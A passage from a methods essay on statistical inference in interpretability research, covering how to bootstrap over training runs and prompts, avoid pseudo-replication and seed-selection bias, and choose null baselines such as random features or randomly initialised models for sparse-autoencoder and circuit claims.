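4. Calculate the summary of the curve, such as the median of these averages.

The middle 95% of the summaries is an interval for the summary of the real curve. To test the null hypothesis, she first subtracts each specification's overall average from its results, so that every specification has an average effect of zero. The p-value is then

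p = (1 + number of replicates at least as extreme as the real curve)/(1 + number of replicates).

If two recipes use the same starting weights, the analyst should draw the same seeds for both, as Sellam and colleagues do for paired comparisons. Otherwise, she should draw each recipe's runs independently.

For circuits, a researcher can save each connection's score on each prompt pair, average the scores over each random draw of pairs, and reapply the selection rule. This shows how much the circuit varies between draws, but a circuit has no average to subtract, so a test needs another kind of null.

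Later work differs on how to resample templates and the prompts within them. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) draws templates and then prompts within each one. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes this two-stage version as more conservative than keeping each group whole. One reason is that a template's average already contains chance differences between its prompts, and the second draw adds them again. Neither version works well with few templates. *Copying Before Suppression* had only three or four, so it also reports intervals that ignore templates. An analyst with so few could treat them as fixed and resample prompts within each.

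*Does Morphological Correctness Matter for Tokenization?* (2026) averages over three seeds before resampling the test items, and reports the spread between seeds separately. It warns that the interval from resampling items doesn't show whether an effect would survive retraining. This is a cautious way to report three seeds, but it doesn't provide a single test of whether a claim holds for both new runs and new prompts.

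### The cost of new runs and the limits of old ones

The closest equivalent of shuffling the hurricane names would be to train new dictionaries for every replicate. With four recipes and five runs each, 500 replicates would take 10,000 dictionaries. Ordinary regressions are quick to refit, and specr refits its 24 specifications 1,000 times in about two seconds. But Sellam and colleagues estimate that each of their 25 BERT models took 1,728 hours on Google's TPU chips, so 500 new sets would take about 21.6 million hours. SAEs usually need much less compute, but few researchers could train thousands of them for one test.

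Reusing a fixed stock of runs costs almost nothing, but it underestimates run variation. Drawing R runs with replacement from a stock of R gives an average whose variance is, in expectation, only (R − 1)/R of the correct one. A single run gives zero variance, however uncertain the recipe's average really is. The table shows what this means for one recipe, if its runs follow a normal distribution and prompt variation is negligible:

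| Runs | Different samples the bootstrap can draw | Standard error relative to the correct one | Actual coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.71 | about 50% |
| 3 | 10 | 0.82 | about 75% |
| 5 | 126 | 0.89 | about 85% |
| 10 | 92,378 | 0.95 | about 90% |

A test of the average over several recipes is more accurate because it uses more runs in total. With four equally variable recipes and five runs each, the false-positive rate is about 10% rather than the intended 5%. Multiplying each run's deviation from its recipe's average by √(R/(R − 1)) corrects the variance and lowers the rate to about 7%. For a single recipe with few runs, the t interval from the previous section is safer.

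*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) recommends at least ten runs, because average scores on a mathematics competition varied greatly with one or two runs and much less with ten. Those runs repeat an evaluation rather than the training of a dictionary, so ten is only a rough guide here.

Resampling cannot show what a run outside the stock would have done. In the invented table of four recipes, the average effect is 0.275. After the analyst subtracts each recipe's average, the most extreme replicate she can draw averages only 0.225, so the p-value will be as small as the number of replicates allows. The evidence is still strong, since 0.275 is more than six times its standard error of 0.042, but the tiny p-value partly reflects the limited stock of runs.

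### Errors that make a curve look too certain

Suppose the analyst runs 100 specifications with five seeds each and treats the 500 runs as independent results. This is pseudo-replication, and it makes her interval too narrow. If shared prompts or dictionaries give the results an average correlation of only 0.1, the correct standard error is about seven times as large as the one she calculated, and her 500 results give about as much precision as ten independent ones.

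An analyst can check whether an interval wrongly treats results as independent by entering every specification twice. The copies add no information, so the interval shouldn't change, but one that assumes independence will shrink by a factor of √2. In the resampling algorithm, a specification and its copy always use the same runs and prompts, so the interval for the average stays the same. Replicates must be the same size as the real data. An early version of specr refitted each specification on too many rows, which made the null curves too narrow and the p-values too small.

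Resampling the specifications, as Mahale does for his flip rate, shows how the result depends on which specifications are in the grid. He states that his intervals apply only to that grid. Such an interval supports no conclusion about new prompts or runs, and it could be too narrow or too wide for that purpose. In the invented table, resampling the four recipe averages gives a standard error of 0.074 for the overall average, compared with 0.042 from the variation between runs. The warning sign is an interval that narrows when the analyst adds options without collecting new runs or prompts.

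Choosing the best run also introduces bias. If run effects follow a normal distribution, the highest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the recipe's mean. If each run has a 5% chance of a false positive and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. Runs tested on the same prompts are usually correlated, which lowers this figure but keeps it above 5%. The best runs of the four invented recipes have effects of 0.60, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.40. A curve of these would make the effect look strong and almost independent of the recipe, although recipe D averages only 0.10. The simplest check is to train one new run of each recipe and see whether the effects fall.

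Picard (2021), in *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, trained a small image classifier with 10,000 seeds and found accuracies from 89.01% to 90.83%, so the best seed beat the mean of 90.02% by 0.81 points. He also points out that researchers can search through seeds without intending to. Each time they adjust and retrain a model, they get another random draw, and they may keep an adjustment that did nothing because the draw was lucky. The same could happen to an analyst who keeps changing her SAE recipe until a feature appears.

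Selection causes less bias if it uses a different measure from the one she reports. If she keeps the run with the lowest loss, and lower loss has a correlation of 0.5 with a larger effect, the expected bias is half of 1.16, or 0.58 standard deviations. With no correlation, there is no bias under these assumptions, but her interval still has to account for the selection. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes small classifiers chosen as the best of 100 seeds by validation loss. An ordinary bootstrap would select the same seed in about 63% of samples, so the researchers smoothed the distribution of seeds before resampling. Smoothing requires enough runs to estimate that distribution, and five are probably too few.

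Averages can also hide failures. If three runs have effects of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.2, their average is 0.3, and a joint test of averages does not show that the claim failed in one run. The analyst should report the share of runs in which the claim holds, and could use the lowest such share on the curve as another summary. Three runs may be too few to reveal the problem. If a claim fails in a third of all runs, there is a 30% chance that three runs will show no failure, and the analyst would need eight runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

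### Choosing what counts as no effect

Subtracting the averages tests whether the effect differs from zero, but zero is not always a suitable baseline, because ablating almost any active feature may damage a model's predictions a little. If the claim is that the feature for country names in court citations matters especially for those citations, a better comparison is with random features from the same dictionary that are active about as often and as strongly. The analyst applies every type of ablation to these features too.

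A result that exceeds this baseline is unlikely to come merely from disturbing the model by a similar amount. It could still reflect another property of the feature, such as a general role in legal text, unless the random features share that property. Drawing random features many times tests only whether the feature is special in the dictionaries she has. To test a claim about the recipe, she can subtract the random features' average effect from the chosen feature's effect for each run and prompt, then resample the differences with the algorithm above. This requires more ablations but no new training.

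The same principle applies to circuits, but the random ones must match in size. Mahale compared his circuits with random circuits of the same sizes. Over all pairs, claims from his circuits disagreed more often than claims from random ones (73.2% compared with 67.7%). Among pairs of circuits of equal size, they disagreed less often (27.5% compared with 42.3%). Large random circuits touch every component of the model, so they all lead to the same claim, which lowered the overall rate for random circuits. Using the same set of sizes was therefore not enough, and the rates had to be compared within each size.

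A model with random weights provides a different null. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this null and takes its title from a brain-scanning study that found apparently meaningful activity in a dead salmon shown photographs of people. In a similar demonstration with a randomly initialised BERT, some activations correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative. Correcting for the number of correlations tested would remove this result. Effects that are larger than chance but no larger than those in a random network are harder cases.

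The random-model null can show that a finding doesn't come only from the text, the architecture or the method of analysis. It suits claims about how interpretable or reproducible features are, since SAEs trained on random models can also produce features with convincing explanations. It is a poor test of an ablation effect, because a random model can't complete court citations, so almost any effect in the trained model would exceed its result. It also requires training new dictionaries for every recipe, preferably on several random models, since their weights are also drawn at random.

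*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other nulls, such as randomising only one block of layers or using a partly trained model. Randomising one block can show whether a finding depends on what that block learned, and using a partly trained model can show whether the finding was present earlier in training. The analyst should choose the null before she sees the results, because a null that is too easy to reject makes any claim look well supported.

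### Inference from a grid that is not a sample

Some researchers object that a list of defensible specifications is not a random sample, so it can't support conclusions about a population. Mahale calculates no p-values across specifications for this reason. The objection is correct for any analysis that treats specifications as random draws.

The joint test doesn't require the specifications to be a sample. Its populations are the prompts and training runs the researcher could have drawn, and its p-value is the probability that they would produce a curve at least this extreme if none of the listed specifications had an effect. Similarly, a drug experiment can sample patients while testing two doses that the researcher chose. If a grid is too large to run, Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random subset. The results support conclusions about the rest of the grid, but not about options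 that nobody listed.

The objection does limit what a summary means. The median of the four invented recipe averages is 0.25. If the analyst adds two close variants of D that also average 0.10, the median falls to 0.15, even though the model hasn't changed. The developers of specr long hesitated to include the joint test because, as Del Giudice and Gangestad warned, a few poorly justified options can dominate a grid. Publishing the list of specifications in advance prevents the analyst from adjusting it to suit the result, but it doesn't justify the options.

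A significant joint test also shows only that at least one specification probably has an effect. Recipe A alone could produce a significant average for the four invented recipes. To claim that the effect holds under every recipe, the analyst has to test each one separately and find that all of them pass. Only A and B pass, as the intervals from each recipe's own runs showed.
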